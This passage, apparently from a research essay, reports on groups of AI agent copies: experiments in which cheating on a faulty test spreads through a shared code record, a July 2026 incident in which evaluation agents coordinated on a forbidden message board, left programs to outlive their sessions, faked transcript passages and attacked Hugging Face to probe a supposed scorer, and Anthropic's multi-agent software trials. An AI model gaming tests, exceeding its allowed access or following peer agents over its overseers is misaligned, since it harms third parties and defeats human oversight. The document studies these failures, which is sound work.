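A second surgeon who reviews a risky operation may have trained elsewhere and seen different patients die. A second copy of a model has neither advantage. Telling the copy to argue against the plan gives it a reason to object but leaves it with the same blind spots. Giving it different evidence, such as its own inspection of the tank, would help more.

Copies can also behave too much alike without making decisions together. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a shared project at the same moment, 18 gave their working version of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents with no way to coordinate had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They flooded it with requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Each agent was doing roughly what would have worked if it had been the only one. A single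 controller would have put the jobs in a queue, and a group of people would at least have tried different things.

Dissenters also need the other agents to listen, and the newest models may be getting better at this. In Anthropic's hidden-profile tests, groups of four Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. But agents in those tests knew something useful that the others didn't, and it is harder to object when everyone has the same facts and the others are already breaking a rule.

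### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Vaid studied this situation in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents were told not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

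When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a file of code from earlier rounds, with a label showing whether the system had accepted each submission. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A single accepted cheat also raised the rate of cheating in other models, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra.

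Agents seem to have treated a label of "accepted" as permission to cheat. Among lone agents with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when told that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that saw an empty record without that statement. But agents also copied cheats that the system had rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw the results cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that the record also gave agents a method, since an agent whose correct program kept failing could look there and find something that passed.

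Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent named the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

The effect resembles the normalization of deviance at NASA, where each safe landing made the next flight easier to approve. But NASA's engineers had analysed the damage and believed it was safe, while these agents broke a rule in their instructions. NASA's habit also took years to form, whereas here one entry in a shared file was enough. A designer might add such a file so that all copies have the same knowledge. Patel's central AI, which would reabsorb what its copies learn, would need some way to avoid learning their shortcuts.

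Copies do have an unusual defence against bad habits, because a fresh copy can replace one that has picked them up. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, even with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When Vaid gave the second problem to a fresh agent that had only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The bad habit was mostly in the context, so starting again removed most of it. NASA couldn't have replaced its engineers overnight with equally skilled ones who had never watched a damaged booster return safely. But a fresh copy also lacks any useful experience that the notes leave out.

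Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating doesn't always spread.

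Vaid changed one feature at a time, so these experiments can show that the record caused the cheating. They don't measure how often such cheating starts in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and used only programming problems with a faulty test. Running copies doesn't inevitably lead to cheating, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Training presumably explains some of this, although Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did.

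### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident began while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Each agent had to break into a practice program by exploiting one particular weakness. The evaluation's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in an internal OpenAI system.

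The roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the investigators from METR and Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the agents had different tasks and had seen different things.

The agents began to organize themselves within hours. The agent that started the board was running short of its computing allowance, so it passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and far more computing left. The successor handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of them. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Agents also agreed on terms for claiming ownership of a shared resource, asking others to hold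 off, and vetoing a proposal.

These rules sometimes worked well. When the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding and the file vanished, another agent announced a countdown, heard no objection and uploaded its own copy. The first agent later returned and thanked it. At other times the rules broke down:

- One agent proposed a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead.
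- Another found that somebody had overwritten its work although it had asked everyone to wait.
- A third accidentally posted under a colleague's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted.

After the mistaken identity, some agents began signing messages cryptographically, and at least one appears to have trusted a signature without checking it. The copies had the same training and no careers to protect, but they still needed task owners, deadlines and proof of identity. The investigators think the group reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached. They couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

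The attack grew out of a shared mistake. Agents had quickly worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they concluded from a paper describing the evaluation that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had no such scorer, and any of these agents could have submitted its answer and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days on ways to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked.

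The agents couldn't correct this mistake by pooling what they knew, because none of them had the missing fact. An agent stopped running once it submitted an answer, so it couldn't report that it had passed. Some agents tried to get around this by leaving behind programs that would send a message about the scoring. The agents did correct one another on other questions. When some of their systems began resetting unexpectedly, one theory was that the systems were short of memory, and agents dropped it after others reported counterexamples.

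The agents disagreed much less about whether to attack. Of the 533 active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined in. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another asked permission to email a researcher for access to private data. A colleague that was probably taking part in the attack vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the agent obeyed. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none that had done so. Some thought it wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, and others reported their concerns to the message board.

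One agent's reasoning was "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is what Vaid's results would lead us to expect, although an investigation of a single incident can't establish how much the example of other agents mattered. The investigators used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
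|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared systems or login details | 66 |
| Exploring opportunities as they arose | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of these motives fit a reckless agent better than one that wants power for its own sake. The agents' interest in systems and login details is a partial exception, though they mostly hoped that more access would help with the evaluation. Many also did things for the group that could only hurt their own chances. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their tasks, occasionally after pressure from others, and the investigators saw no sign of free-riding. This is close to the unity of values that Bostrom and Shulman described,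 although the aim the agents shared was unwelcome.

The agents combined what they knew, and their cooperation led to the harm to Hugging Face, so the attack was not a coordination failure in the sense used here. If each agent had stayed isolated, as OpenAI intended, the harm would probably have been much smaller.

The investigators had unusually good evidence, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' private reasoning. But they had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. It made errors and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained small passages that agents had faked. All the agents studied had found a forbidden message board, most of them after receiving an impossible task, so their conduct doesn't show how often copies would join such an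 attack in normal use.

### Large groups on long software projects

Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own computer and access to a shared forum and code repository. Agents submitted new code as proposed changes, which then had to be merged into the main version. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they completed few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and agents abandoned them.

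Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes into the game, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. This recreated the silos that people blame for disasters in human organizations. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent model in the test, both shared files and merged most of its work.

Anthropic told some groups to form whatever teams they liked, divided others into specific teams such as programmers and play-testers, and appointed a chief executive in the rest. How the groups were organized made little difference, and the games were bad in every case. This is weak evidence that putting one agent in charge doesn't help, because Anthropic also found that the models had poor taste in games, which better management wouldn't have fixed.

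Groups did better on work with fewer connections between the parts. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects, review one another's findings and submit them to a separate agent for a final decision. Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws this way, while independent agents with fixed assignments found 21 using about a quarter as much computation. About half of the flaws the group found were in parts of the software that the independent agents had no instructions to search. In the parts that both searched, the two methods used about the same amount of computation per flaw. The agents in the group also built tools and specialized. Both methods found 12 of the same flaws, and the independent agents found nine that the group missed.

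Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) generally advises developers to start with the simplest arrangement that could work and watch where it struggles. A company's reports on its own models show what can go wrong, but not how often it does in customers' projects.

These results may also soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that many groups of agents depend on elaborate prompts, and predicts that developers will train agents to cooperate instead. Such training might well reduce abandoned code and sabotage between copies, but it could also make agents more willing to follow one another. One researcher told the investigators of the Hugging Face attack that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many took orders from strangers on a message board.
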